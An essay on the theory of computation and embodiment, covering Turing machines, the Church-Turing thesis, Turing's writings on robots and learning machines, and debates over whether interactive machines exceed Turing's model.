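# Perception and action in the physical world as a problem for theories of machine computation

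## Computation as calculation, and what sensing and acting add

The theory of computation is the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a definite, step-by-step method can solve. It dates from 1936, when Alan Turing in Cambridge and Alonzo Church in Princeton independently published exact definitions of such a method. Both definitions describe calculation, in which symbols go in, symbols come out, and nothing that happens elsewhere in the meantime affects the result. Animals and robots, by contrast, act on surroundings that they sense only in part and that keep changing. Some writers on robotics, psychology and philosophy conclude from this that a machine built to calculate will meet limits on the way to superintelligence, meaning a machine that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual activity. Others think the difference is a matter of engineering.

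### What Turing modelled

In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who did arithmetic by rote for a living. Many thousands of them worked in business, government and research, as the philosopher Jack Copeland recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997). Turing (1936) set out to describe their work in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. He did so to address the mathematician David Hilbert's Entscheidungsproblem, or decision problem, which was the problem of finding a method that a person could carry out to settle whether any given formula in a basic system of logic is provable. Turing and Church both proved that no such method exists, and such a proof first requires defining precisely everything that a person following a method can do.

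Turing's 1936 analysis starts with a person calculating on squared paper, like the pages of a child's arithmetic book. At each step the person is in one of a finite number of "states of mind" and either changes a symbol or shifts attention to a nearby square. The person looks at only a few squares at a time, because long rows of figures can't be taken in at a glance. To tell whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number, for example, one has to tick off the figures. Turing argued that the number of symbols must be finite because, with infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart, and he argued the same way about states of mind. The analysis therefore includes the eye and the hand, but only to recognise a mark in a square and replace it.

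A Turing machine does this kind of calculation without the person. It has an unlimited tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite list, and a head that scans one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a table of rules specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, the physical model was the teleprinter, with a tape that could run in both directions. Turing also described a universal machine, which does the work of any other Turing machine when given that machine's rules on its tape, and nearly all modern computers follow this plan.

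### Adding one and one by hand

De Mol (2018), in *Turing Machines*, gives a small machine that adds two whole numbers. A number appears on the tape as a block of 1s with one more 1 than the number itself, so that 0 is "1", 1 is "11" and 2 is "111". A single 0 separates the two blocks, and every empty square counts as 0. With letters for the states, these are the rules:

| State | If the symbol is 0 | If the symbol is 1 |
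|---|---|---|
| A | (no rule) | write 0, move right, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to C | write 1, move right, stay in B |
| C | write 0, move right, go to D | write 1, move left, stay in C |
| D | (no rule) | write 0, move right, halt |

To add one and one, the machine starts in state A with 1 1 0 1 1 on the tape and its head over the leftmost 1. The run takes six steps.

| Step | State | Square | Reads | Writes | Moves | Tape afterwards |
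|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | first | 1 | 0 | right | 0 1 0 1 1 |
| 2 | B | second | 1 | 1 | right | 0 1 0 1 1 |
| 3 | B | third | 0 | 1 | left | 0 1 1 1 1 |
| 4 | C | second | 1 | 1 | left | 0 1 1 1 1 |
| 5 | C | first | 0 | 0 | right | 0 1 1 1 1 |
| 6 | D | second | 1 | 0 | right, halts | 0 0 1 1 1 |

The machine erases one 1, fills the gap between the blocks with a 1, then goes back and erases another. Three 1s remain, which represent the number 2. The same table works for any pair of numbers, and the run takes 2n + 4 steps, where n is the number on the left.

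A function pairs every possible input with one value, as addition pairs 3 and 4 with 7. To compute a function, a machine must give the right value for every one of those inputs. In *The Broad Conception of Computation*, Copeland follows Turing and calls addition computable because a single machine can print the right sum and halt, whichever two whole numbers it starts with. The input has to be a finite string of symbols, and in the basic model somebody writes it on the tape before the machine starts.

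### The Church-Turing thesis and a stronger claim

Logicians call a method "effective" if it meets four conditions, which Copeland lists in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. The method consists of a finite number of exact instructions. It gives the result in a finite number of steps if carried out without error. A person could, at least in principle, carry it out with only paper and pencil. Carrying it out takes no insight or ingenuity. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that if a person can work out a function's values by an effective method, some Turing machine can compute that function. The converse is easy to show, since a person can work through a machine's table by rote, as in the six steps above.

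The thesis links an informal idea to an exact one, and Turing thought that any argument for it must appeal to intuition. Saul Kripke and others have since argued that it can be proved. The usual evidence for it is that Church's definition, though very different from Turing's, picks out the same functions, as do the other analyses that logicians have tried.

Many writers have taken the Church-Turing thesis to mean that a Turing machine can do whatever any machine can do, which is a much larger claim. Copeland's version of the larger claim, which he calls the maximality thesis, is that an effective method can compute every function that a machine can generate. The logician Robin Gandy was perhaps the first to separate the two claims explicitly, in 1980. An analysis of what clerks can do with pencils doesn't support the larger claim, because a machine might have basic operations that no clerk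 could perform. If "machine" covers anything one can coherently describe, the larger claim is false. Copeland's counterexample is a Turing machine that completes each step in half the time of the one before, and so gets through infinitely many steps in a finite time. It could find out whether any given Turing machine ever halts by writing 0, simulating that machine, and changing the 0 to 1 if the simulation stops. No ordinary Turing machine can do this for every case. The accelerating machine is only notional, and Copeland regards it as an open question whether the larger claim holds for machines that obey the actual laws of physics.

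The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland gave an example of the larger reading in 1990. They wrote that, by Turing's results, a standard digital computer with the right program, enough memory and "sufficient time" can display "any systematic pattern of responses to the environment whatsoever". Copeland, who quotes them in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, objects that Turing proved no such thing about functions in general. A further problem is that they jump from computing a function to responding to an environment. Even if the maximality thesis were true of every machine that anyone could build, it would cover only which outputs go with which inputs, not whether an output comes soon enough to be useful or moves anything.

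### Adding two numbers and catching a ball

Suppose someone throws a ball at ten metres a second to a catcher five metres away. The ball arrives in half a second, and gravity pulls it about 1.2 metres below a straight path. The catcher sees it leave, starts to move a hand, sees more of the flight, corrects the movement and closes the fingers. Catching the ball involves four things that adding one and one does not, and the 1936 theory has no term for any of them.

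Input arrives during the run. The hand starts to move before most of the flight has happened, whereas the adding machine had both numbers on its tape before its first step. Turing defined "choice machines", which stop at certain points until an outside operator decides how they should continue, but he dealt only with machines that run by themselves. Computers have long been used differently. Copeland points out that many ordinary programs, such as those for air traffic control and cash-machine networks, are designed never to finish. Some computer scientists claim that this kind of interaction exceeds what Turing machines can do, but that claim is disputed.

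A ball must be caught in time, whereas a function counts as computable, in De Mol's words, if some machine computes it "regardless of the amount of time it takes". Turing imagined a clerk who stops after every step, leaves a note on how to continue, and forgets the work. The clerk still gets the right answer, but someone who tried to catch a ball this way would miss it. Later theorists counted steps and studied how their number grows with the size of the input, but a step has no fixed duration. The adding machine needs 2n + 4 steps, and its table doesn't specify whether each takes a nanosecond or a week.

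Catching a ball also requires a physical effect. Addition produces a row of marks, and any other marks in the same pattern would do as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) says the mathematical theory treats computation "without regard to physical implementation". A Turing machine with a suitable program can calculate where the ball will be, but the ball will still land on the floor unless something moves a hand to catch it. Copeland's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a parallel from chemistry, where a single step in some enzyme-based algorithms consists of an enzyme binding to a particular molecule. The universal Turing machine cannot perform that step, though it can calculate how the whole system will behave.

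Finally, sensing and acting raise the question of what the symbols refer to. In the six-step run, "11" stood for the number one because De Mol adopted that convention. If the blocks are read as tallies instead, "11" means two, and the same steps turn 2 and 2 into 3. Nothing on the tape favours either reading. This does no harm in arithmetic, because the person using the machine supplies the convention. But in catching, whatever inside the catcher stands for the ball's position has to track the actual ball, whether or not anybody interprets it. Grounding is whatever connects a system's symbols or internal states to the things they are about. Philosophers disagree about whether even plain computation requires it. On the "semantic" accounts that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, only the processing of representations counts as computation.

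These omissions suited Turing's purpose. He wanted to show that certain methods do not exist, and allowing unlimited time and tape made his result stronger, because if no machine can compute something under those conditions, none can compute it in half a second. But the fact that a Turing machine can compute something is no evidence that a given computer can do so before the ball arrives.

### Transducers and the perception-action loop

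Engineers supply part of what is missing with transducers, which convert a physical quantity into a signal or a signal into a physical effect. Sensors do the first, as when a camera chip converts light into numbers, and actuators do the second, as when a motor converts an electrical command into a turning force. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) defines embodied AI as systems that perceive and act in the physical world "through sensors and actuators". Driverless cars, drones and humanoid robots are examples. Transducers fall outside Turing's model because each has an input or an output that is not a symbol. A computer without a camera or other source of images cannot see, whatever program it runs.

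A system with both sensors and actuators can enter a perception-action loop, in which what it senses guides its actions, and its actions change what it senses next. When the catcher turns their head, their view changes, and they adjust their reach in response. *Towards general embodied intelligence* (2026) describes embodied systems as continuously refining their strategies from "observation, action, and feedback".

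Three functions are enough to write the loop down. Call them f, g and h:

- next action = f(all sensor readings so far)
- next state of the world = g(present state of the world, action)
- next sensor reading = h(next state of the world)

Adding two numbers takes one application of f to a fixed input, whereas catching a ball takes repeated applications, with each new input depending, through g and h, on the actions f has already produced. If the sensor delivers digits, f is a function from strings of symbols to strings of symbols, and the theory of 1936 applies to it directly. g and h are matters of physics and of the design of the sensor and actuator. The time each cycle takes depends partly on these and partly on the speed of the computer.

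### Superintelligence in intellectual terms

The standard definitions of superintelligence stay close to f. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good inferred that such a machine could design still better ones. The definition covers the design but not mining the metal or assembling the parts, which are not intellectual work in the same way. Good did write that memory and meaning need "embodiment" in the machine, but he meant that they must have some physical form inside it, as they do in a brain, not that the machine needs arms and legs.

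Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect whose cognitive performance greatly exceeds that of humans in nearly every domain of interest. In a passage quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), Bostrom calls this definition "noncommittal" about how the intellect is implemented. His earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, is a little wider, since it includes general wisdom and social skills as well as scientific creativity. A machine that planned operations better than any surgeon but could not hold a scalpel might still qualify under either definition. Recent writers on robotics have felt the need for another term, and *Physical AI* (2026) sets a separate goal of "Physical AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a system that must act effectively across different tasks, surroundings and bodies.

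A gap in a theory of computation need not limit machines, just as the absence of ink from arithmetic doesn't stop people from keeping ledgers. The 2026 literature is divided on how much the gap matters for sensing and acting. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that intelligence requires reference but not a body, partly on the ground that a computer's physical form doesn't affect its computations. *Towards general embodied intelligence* claims that AI without a body tends to generalise poorly in real, changing settings. The open question is which of the four omissions (input during the run, deadlines, physical effects and reference), if any, limit what a machine can become, and which can be addressed with just a camera, a motor and a fast enough chip.

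## Where Turing put the senses and the body

Turing knew that a machine could take signals from outside and could have cameras and wheels. He wrote about both possibilities between 1936 and 1951 but mostly chose to leave them out, more for reasons of cost and convenience than because of any theorem.

### Machines that wait for an operator

In Turing's 1936 paper, the table of an automatic machine determines every move. For some combinations of state and symbol, the table of a choice machine does not determine the next move, and an "external operator" has to make an "arbitrary choice". Turing had formal logic in mind, where several rules of inference may apply to the formulas derived so far and someone has to pick one.

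The operator in Turing's 1936 paper resembles a simple environment, since the machine receives input from outside during its run. But in logic the operator is easy to replace. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, Turing suggested building a logical system into a computer and running through every possible arrangement of choices in order until a suitable proof turned up. This works because a wrong choice in logic wastes only time, and the formulas are still there for the next attempt. Someone trying to catch a ball can't go back and try every other way of catching it. The operator can also take as long as they like, because the machine waits. Turing did not claim in 1936 that the operator lets a machine do more than an automatic one can, and computer scientists now disagree about whether it does.

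Daylight (2023), in *True Turing*, argues that Turing never believed automatic machines fully describe computation in the real world. Part of the evidence is circumstantial. As a young man, Turing read the astronomers Arthur Eddington and James Jeans, and Eddington held that mathematical symbols could not capture everything in nature. Daylight offers this as an interpretation for other historians to consider. The more modest claim that Turing knew where a calculating machine ended doesn't depend on a theory about his philosophy, because he made the point himself several times after the war.

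### Handling information and moving earth

After the war Turing designed an electronic computer, the Automatic Computing Engine. In a 1947 lecture he divided the people around it into masters, who would plan its instructions, and servants, who would feed it punched cards, repair it and collect its data. The servants would "take the place of limbs", he said, until "mechanical and electrical limbs and sense organs" replaced them. On this view, a transducer does a clerk's job. Turing's example was a device that followed a drawn curve and took numbers from it directly, which would save having "girls" read off the values and punch them on cards.

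In his 1948 report, Turing classified machinery as "controlling" if it only deals with information and "active" if its purpose is to produce a definite physical effect. A bulldozer is active, while the ACE and, in Turing's view, the brain are controlling. A bulldozer with very faint effects would be useless, but a controlling machine's effects can be as faint as one likes, provided they remain distinguishable.

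Turing limited universality in the same way in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a 1951 radio talk. He said that a digital computer could replace any rival calculating machine, meaning one that takes in data and eventually prints its results, but that it "will not replace a bulldozer or a steam-engine or a telescope". Since a bulldozer pushes things and a telescope gathers light, the exceptions include both machines that act and machines that sense. The Churchlands' 1990 claim leaves out this qualification.

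In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing described a machine with a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless somebody outside stops it with a lever. A lamp lights in one of the wheel's three positions. If the wheel starts in position 1 and the lamp lights in position 3, two clicks light the lamp, and the lever can then keep it lit. A table lists the wheel's next position for each current position and lever setting, so anyone who knows the starting position and every movement of the lever can work out all the later positions. Turing concluded that a digital computer could mimic any machine of this kind, given enough storage and provided that it calculated "sufficiently quickly". The table covers the machine's response to every possible input, but it cannot be used to predict when somebody will move the lever, because the source of the input is outside the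 machine.

### A machine with a teacher

Turing devoted much of his 1948 report to signals from outside the machine, which he called "interference". The word covered anything from replacing parts with a screwdriver to simply giving the machine information. He wrote that people, considered as machines, are "subject to very much interference", because they are always talking to one another and taking in sights and sounds. A person comes close to being a machine without interference only when concentrating. The clerk in his 1936 paper is in that condition, with everything but the page shut out.

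Turing designed the P-type machine so that a teacher could train it by interference. It starts with an incomplete table of rules and tentatively fills each gap it reaches with a random digit. A punishment signal ("pain") erases all the tentative entries, and a reward signal ("pleasure") makes them permanent. The teacher can also communicate "unemotionally" through the machine's sense lines, each carrying a 0 or a 1, and can see the acts the machine performs.

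Turing's small example has five situations, which correspond to the states of a Turing machine. From situation s, the machine goes to the situation whose number is the remainder when 2s is divided by 5 if the deciding digit is 0, or when 2s + 1 is divided by 5 if the digit is 1. A remainder of 0 stands for situation 5. The machine has one sense line, S1, and a one-digit memory, M1.

| Situation | Visible act | Change to memory | Source of the deciding digit | Next if 0 | Next if 1 |
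|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | trainable entry | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | B | set M1 to 1 | trainable entry | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | B | none | trainable entry | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | A | set M1 to 0 | sense line S1 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | C | none | memory M1 | 5 | 1 |

Turing worked his machines by hand, and suggested writing tentative entries in pencil and permanent ones in ink. His sample run begins in situation 3 with all three trainable entries blank.

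| Moment | Situation | Visible act | Deciding digit | Next situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | B | 0, at random, now in pencil | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | A | 1, at random, now in pencil | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | B | 0, from the pencilled entry | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | A | 1, from the pencilled entry | 3 |
| 5 and 6 | 3, then 1 | B, then A | as at moments 3 and 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | B | 0, from the pencilled entry; the teacher then punishes | 1 |
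| 8 | 1 | A | 0, at random | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | B | 0, at random | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | A | 1, from the sense line | 4 |
| 11 | 4 | A | 1, from the sense line | 4 |
| 12 | 4 | A | 0, from the sense line | 3 |

From outside, the teacher sees B A B A B A B and punishes the machine for repeating itself. The punishment erases both pencilled digits, and the random digits that replace them take the machine to situation 4. The teacher holds it there by keeping the sense line at 1, and releases it by changing the line to 0. The teacher gives no reward during this stretch, so the machine writes no digits in ink.

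This is a limited perception-action loop, because the machine's acts affect its later input only through a person who watches the letters and reacts to them. The teacher's decisions determine the functions g and h, which depend on physics and the design of the sensors in catching a ball. Input arrives during the run, as it does for a catcher, but the "moments" have no fixed length, and act A is only a letter that refers to nothing and has no physical effect that matters.

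Turing hoped to train a P-type machine into a universal machine, but managed it only after adding an external memory. The memory had a loop of 64 squares, scanned one at a time, and a main store of 2^32 (about four billion) digits. Turing connected the symbol on the scanned square to a sense line and counted moving along the loop and changing the symbol as visible acts. The training disappointed him. He let the machine run for a long time under continuous punishment, studied thousands of its acts to work out which situation was which, and then used rewards and punishments to correct the entries one by one. He admitted that this was not much like teaching a child. In *Child machines*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot quotes his complaint that the machine "learnt so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching".

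### The robot and the brain without a body

The same report contains a plan for a robot. One reason Turing believed machines could think was that engineers could already imitate any small part of a person. A microphone, for example, imitates the ear, and a television camera the eye. One could therefore take "a man as a whole" and try to replace every part of him. The robot would have cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels, mechanical hands and an electronic brain, which might stay in one place and control the body from a distance. It would need to "roam the countryside" to have a chance of finding things out for itself.

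Turing called building a robot with a body and senses "probably the 'sure' way" of producing a thinking machine, but rejected it as too slow and impracticable. Built with the techniques of the time, the robot would be immense and would seriously endanger ordinary citizens, yet it would still have no contact with food, sex or sport. According to Proudfoot, some of his colleagues said he was going to "infest the countryside" with a robot that lived on "twigs and scrap iron". Turing proposed instead to see what could be done with a brain "more or less without a body", with at most organs of sight, speech and hearing.

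Turing listed five fields in which the machine might exercise its powers: games such as chess, bridge and poker; the learning of languages; translation; cryptography; and mathematics. He considered games and cryptography the most suitable because they required little contact with the outside world. A chess machine, for example, needs only "eyes" that can tell positions on a special board apart and a way to announce its moves. Translation and mathematics were a little less suitable, and he advised keeping to branches of mathematics that make little use of diagrams. Learning languages would be the most impressive, as "the most human of these activities", but it seemed to depend "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible".

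Turing expected cryptography to be the most rewarding field for machines because he saw a close parallel with physics. The cipher system corresponds to the laws of the universe, the intercepted messages to the evidence, and the day's keys to the constants a physicist must determine. Intercepted messages are easier for a digital machine to handle than most physical evidence because they already consist of separate symbols. A codebreaking machine could therefore do something like science on data that someone else had turned into symbols.

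Rodney Brooks, in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence* (2011), takes the passage as support for the approach he has pursued throughout his career in robotics. He reads Turing as saying that the robot was more likely to succeed, and as rejecting it only because it was impractical with the technology of the time. That is mostly fair, since none of the objections implies that a mind could do just as well without a body. But Turing put "sure" in quotation marks, and a method that copies the whole person is sure because it includes whatever turns out to matter, which doesn't show that the wheels or the hands would matter. Brooks also notes that games, translation and mathematics made up a large part of the first decade of AI research. Few of those researchers can have got the idea from the report, which wasn't published until 1968.

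By 1950 Turing was less definite. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* ends with two ways to begin. Researchers could start with a very abstract activity such as chess, or they could give a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English like a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing did not know which was right and thought people should try both. The second proposal includes the language learning he had doubted two years earlier, and it mentions sense organs but not locomotion.

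In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing proposed a test for thinking, the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine by teleprinter and tries to tell which is which. He saw it as an advantage that this draws "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". He thought that only a small part of the brain's storage served the higher kinds of thinking, and that most of it probably held visual impressions. He therefore expected a billion binary digits of storage to be enough to play the game, "at any rate against a blind man". The machine he wanted to educate would have no legs and possibly no eyes. He cited Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, to show that education needs only communication in both directions between teacher and pupil.

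Helen Keller's education shows that a person can learn without sight or hearing, but Turing needed it to show more. Keller could still walk, touch, taste and smell, and she learned her first words from a teacher who spelled them into her hand. Her case therefore doesn't show that a mind can do without a body.

### Wells and the tape as a world

Turing's trained machine sensed the symbols in its external memory and acted by changing them, which suggests that calculating and perceiving may be more alike than they seem. In his 1994 doctoral thesis, *The External Tape Hypothesis*, the psychologist Andrew Wells proposed that the tape of a Turing machine represents the environment and the control represents the brain. On this reading, scanning a square is perception and writing on it is action. Researchers who treat the mind as a computer usually put the symbols inside the head. Wells thought that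 neither they nor those who model the mind as a network of artificial neurons had properly described the role of the environment, and that Turing's 1936 analysis supplied what was missing.

The view that the tape is outside the machine's control is persuasive as an account of what Turing described, because the tape stands for paper, which is outside the clerk who writes on it. Turing wrote in 1936 that "Computing is normally done by writing certain symbols on paper", a sentence that Hutto, Myin and colleagues place at the head of their chapter, *The Cognitive Basis of Computation*. He called the tape "the analogue of paper" and the scanned symbol the only one of which the machine is, "so to speak, 'directly aware'". He justified his definitions by the limits of human memory, which are the reason a clerk needs paper.

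The difficulty is that a tape never changes by itself. Every symbol a Turing machine reads was either there at the start or written by the machine. If a ball's position were a mark on the tape, the ball would hang in the air until the catcher moved it. *Conjure a sheep out of thin air* (2006), a Times Higher Education review of Wells's later book, repeats his image of a world where nothing happens unless you make it happen. You wake in an empty room, think a sheep would improve it, say "sheep", and one appears.

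Some real surroundings are nearly like this. A sheet of paper or a half-finished jigsaw stays as one left it. Wells's hypothesis fits tasks of that kind well, and it explains how a brain with limited memory can do long calculations. It fails for chess, the first game on Turing's list, because the opponent moves the pieces too. One could repair it by letting something other than the machine write on the tape between steps, but then the table and the starting tape would no longer determine what happens, and the machine would be like the wheel with a lever that somebody else controls. Wells is right that the 1936 machine has a perception-action loop, but nothing except the machine itself changes its tape.

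### The five fields in 2026

Machines without bodies have since succeeded in all five fields. Turing tried out his chess experiment with weak players so that the person would not outplay the machine. Brooks remarks that today only a world champion would have any chance of matching the machine. Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, now routinely translate between major languages.

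The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, a question that invites a diagram. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours, according to Live Science (2026) in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. They proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A mathematician with related unpublished work disputes the credit, but the computer-checked proof stands. The agents did not need to observe any fluid because the equations were already in symbols.

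Cryptography has been about as rewarding as Turing expected. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review before one researcher and an AI model found a way to halve its effective key strength. The model worked for 60 hours, and using it cost about $100,000.

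Turing's doubt about language has fared worst. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, learned to write fluent English from text alone, without a camera, a microphone or wheels. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. As a claim about what is feasible, the doubt was mistaken. The amount of outside contact that a field seemed to need also did not predict when machines would master it, since fluent English came before research-level mathematics and codebreaking. That comparison depends on the level of skill one requires, because programs were proving elementary theorems in the 1950s.

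Turing was thinking of a machine that learned as a child does, from a teacher and a modest amount of talk. GPT-3 learned from roughly 300 billion fragments of words, far more than any child hears. People with eyes, hands and legs wrote nearly all of that text, and much of it describes what they saw and did. In his 1948 report, Turing described a "cultural search", in which people absorb techniques from those around them for some twenty years before adding a few of their own, and he thought that an isolated person develops no intellectual power. Language models get a great deal of that culture in written form, and so learn indirectly from what people have sensed.

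A narrower version of the doubt is still defensible. Sense organs and movement may be necessary for learning a language from as little speech as a child hears, or for words to refer to anything. GPT-3's fluency is not evidence against the first possibility, because GPT-3 was trained on far more text than a child hears. Its fluency doesn't settle the second either, because an interrogator at a teleprinter sees only the words.

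## Whether input during the run exceeds a Turing machine

Turing's wheel with a lever and his P-type machine both took input while they ran, and Turing didn't think either needed a new theory of computation. Peter Wegner, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought such machines did need one. Wegner (1995) claimed in *Tutorial Notes* that a Turing machine with added input actions is "more expressive than computable functions". He took this as a counterexample to the idea that Turing machines capture what people ordinarily mean by computation. If he was right, the limits Turing proved in 1936 don't apply to any robot or networked computer, and any conclusion about machine intelligence that rests on those limits needs revising.

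### Wegner's argument

*The Paradigm Shift from Algorithms to Interaction* (Wegner 1996) gives the fullest version of the argument. It begins with the definition of a Turing machine, which accepts no input while it computes. Most computer systems do accept input as they run. A bank's computer, for example, answers the same balance request differently after each deposit, and the program that answers it neither controls nor predicts the deposits. Wegner argues that the inputs cannot all be written on a finite tape in advance, because an adversary outside the machine can always supply one more. He concludes that the behaviour of an "interaction machine", his name for a Turing machine with input and output actions, does not reduce to that of a Turing machine.

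Wegner also makes a counting argument. An endless input stream is an infinite sequence of symbols, and no list, even an infinite one, can include every such sequence. But an infinite list can include every Turing machine program, so an interaction machine has more possible histories than there are Turing machines.

Wegner is right about the definition and the bank, but the step about the adversary is weak. At any point in a run, the machine has received only finitely many inputs, and a finite tape can hold those. No single finite tape can hold every input that might still come, but the machine doesn't need tomorrow's deposits to work out today's balance. The counting argument has a similar gap, because a very simple rule can apply to more cases than anyone could list. For example, "Copy each symbol as it arrives" is a complete program that handles every infinite sequence.

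### Driving home with a map or a camera

Wegner's favourite example was driving home from work. Goldin and Wegner (2002), in *Paraconsistency of Interactive Computation*, worked it out in detail. An automatic car has to travel across town, and its computer must send a series of signals to the controls. If the computer got all its input before the car moved, it would need a map with every pothole and even every grain of sand, since small things can change the car's course. It would also need to know the weather, because wind pushes the car and shifts the sand. And it would need to know the movements of every pedestrian and driver who might come near. Goldin and Wegner call the assumption that anyone could calculate these in advance a form of fatalism.

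The problem becomes solvable if the car has a video camera and the computer works out each signal from the images so far. A recording of the road from an earlier trip would usually not be enough, because the images have to depend on what the car has just done and on who is crossing the street. Goldin and Wegner conclude that interaction can solve problems that no algorithm can.

The example shows that nobody can calculate the right signals from a map, because the map leaves out the pedestrians. A blindfolded human driver with a perfect memory of the map would crash too, and so would a machine of any other design. The camera adds the missing information. The rule that turns the images so far into the next movement of the wheel is the function f of the perception-action loop, and in a car with a digital computer, f is an ordinary program. The car with the map and the car with the camera have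 different problems to solve, so the fact that one succeeds and the other fails is no evidence about which functions a machine can compute.

### The machine that copies chess moves

One of Wegner's examples is a machine with no knowledge of chess that plays two masters at once, taking Black against master A and White against master B. If A opens by advancing the king's pawn, the machine makes the same move against B, then plays B's reply against A. It copies moves this way until the end. If A wins, the machine has lost to A and beaten B, and if the game is a draw, it has drawn with both. It therefore always scores one point out of two, although either master would beat a beginner every time.

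The program is the copying rule again, which Wegner calls an interactive identity machine. It reads a message, outputs it, and repeats. He claims it has "richer behavior than Turing machines" because it can reproduce whatever its surroundings supply. To A, the machine appears to play like a master because it is passing on B's moves. A and B are playing each other, and without B the machine could not move against A.

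How much the machine can do here depends on where one draws its boundary. The University of Edinburgh's *Feedback on Wegner Paper*, a set of notes for students, makes a related objection to Wegner's distinction between interaction and concurrency (several processes running at once). A model that includes two interacting agents is a model of concurrency, which Wegner accepts algorithms can express. If the model leaves out one agent, the other becomes an interaction machine, though neither agent has changed.

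### A machine with a lasting work tape

Wegner's early papers did not give interaction machines a full mathematical definition. Dina Goldin supplied one for the case of a single stream of inputs. Goldin (2000), in *Persistent Turing Machines as a Model of Interactive Computation*, described her machine as a minimal extension of Turing's. A persistent Turing machine has an input tape, an output tape and a work tape. According to *Turing machines, transition systems, and interaction*, a 2004 paper by Goldin and three colleagues, it carries out an endless series of normal Turing-machine computations. Each one starts when the machine reads an input and ends when it produces an output. The work tape keeps its contents from one computation to the next. In symbols, one round is

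(new output, new work tape) = F(new input, old work tape),

where F is a function that an ordinary Turing machine can compute.

A bank account makes a small example. The work tape holds the balance, which starts at 0.

| Round | Input | Work tape before | Output | Work tape after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | deposit 50 | 0 | done | 50 |
| 2 | balance? | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | withdraw 30 | 50 | done | 20 |
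| 4 | balance? | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | withdraw 40 | 20 | refused | 20 |

The customer asks the same question in rounds 2 and 4 and gets different answers, so the output is a function of all the inputs so far, not just the latest one. An ordinary Turing machine that starts with "deposit 50, balance?, withdraw 30, balance?" on its tape can work through the list from a balance of 0 and print 20. Nobody could have written that tape before round 3 if the customer decided on the withdrawal only after seeing the first balance. But once the request in round 4 has arrived, the whole list exists and the machine can compute the answer from it.

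Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation*, show that a small change turns an ordinary Turing machine with separate input, output and working tapes into a persistent Turing machine. The change replaces every transition to the halting state with a transition to the starting state, so the machine reads more input instead of stopping and keeps the contents of its working tape. They also point out that the teleprinters of Turing's day could record keystrokes on paper tape. If an identical computer read a tape of everything the first had received, it would go through the same states and give the same outputs.

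That is compatible with Goldin and Wegner's remark about recordings. The paper tape reproduces a run that has already happened, so it can't be used to steer a car through new traffic, but it is enough to show that the machine's side of the exchange is ordinary computation.

Goldin and Wegner still call their machines more expressive because they measure expressiveness by how finely an observer can tell machines apart. The bank account and a defective one that wipes its work tape after every round give the same reply to any first input. The difference appears only when the customer deposits 50 and then asks for the balance. Observing an ordinary Turing machine takes one input and one output, whereas observing a persistent one may take a long series of them. The two kinds of behaviour do differ in this way, but an ordinary machine given the same history could work out every output the persistent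 machine produces.

### Where advice comes in

Jiří Wiedermann and Jan van Leeuwen agreed with Wegner that the classical model leaves out a lot of modern computing, but they disagreed with him about what could take a machine beyond it. Their 2001 paper, *Beyond the Turing Limit*, defines an interactive Turing machine that has an input port and an output port instead of input and output tapes. The machine runs forever, and at every step it reads a 0, a 1 or a blank from the input port and writes one of these to the output port. A blank means that nothing is there at the moment, and the machine must respond to any other symbol within a finite time. They conclude that "interactivity alone is not sufficient to break the Turing barrier", because it only changes what the machine works on, from finite strings to infinite ones.

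Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, in *The Turing Machine Paradigm in Contemporary Computing*, then add "advice", which represents somebody upgrading a computer's hardware or software while it is in service. An advice function assigns a finite string of symbols to each positive whole number. At time t the machine may ask for the string belonging to t, or to any earlier time, and receives it in one step. Two restrictions stop the person making the upgrade from just handing over the answers. The string may depend on the time but not on what the machine has read, and its length may grow no faster than some fixed power of t. The advice function need not be computable.

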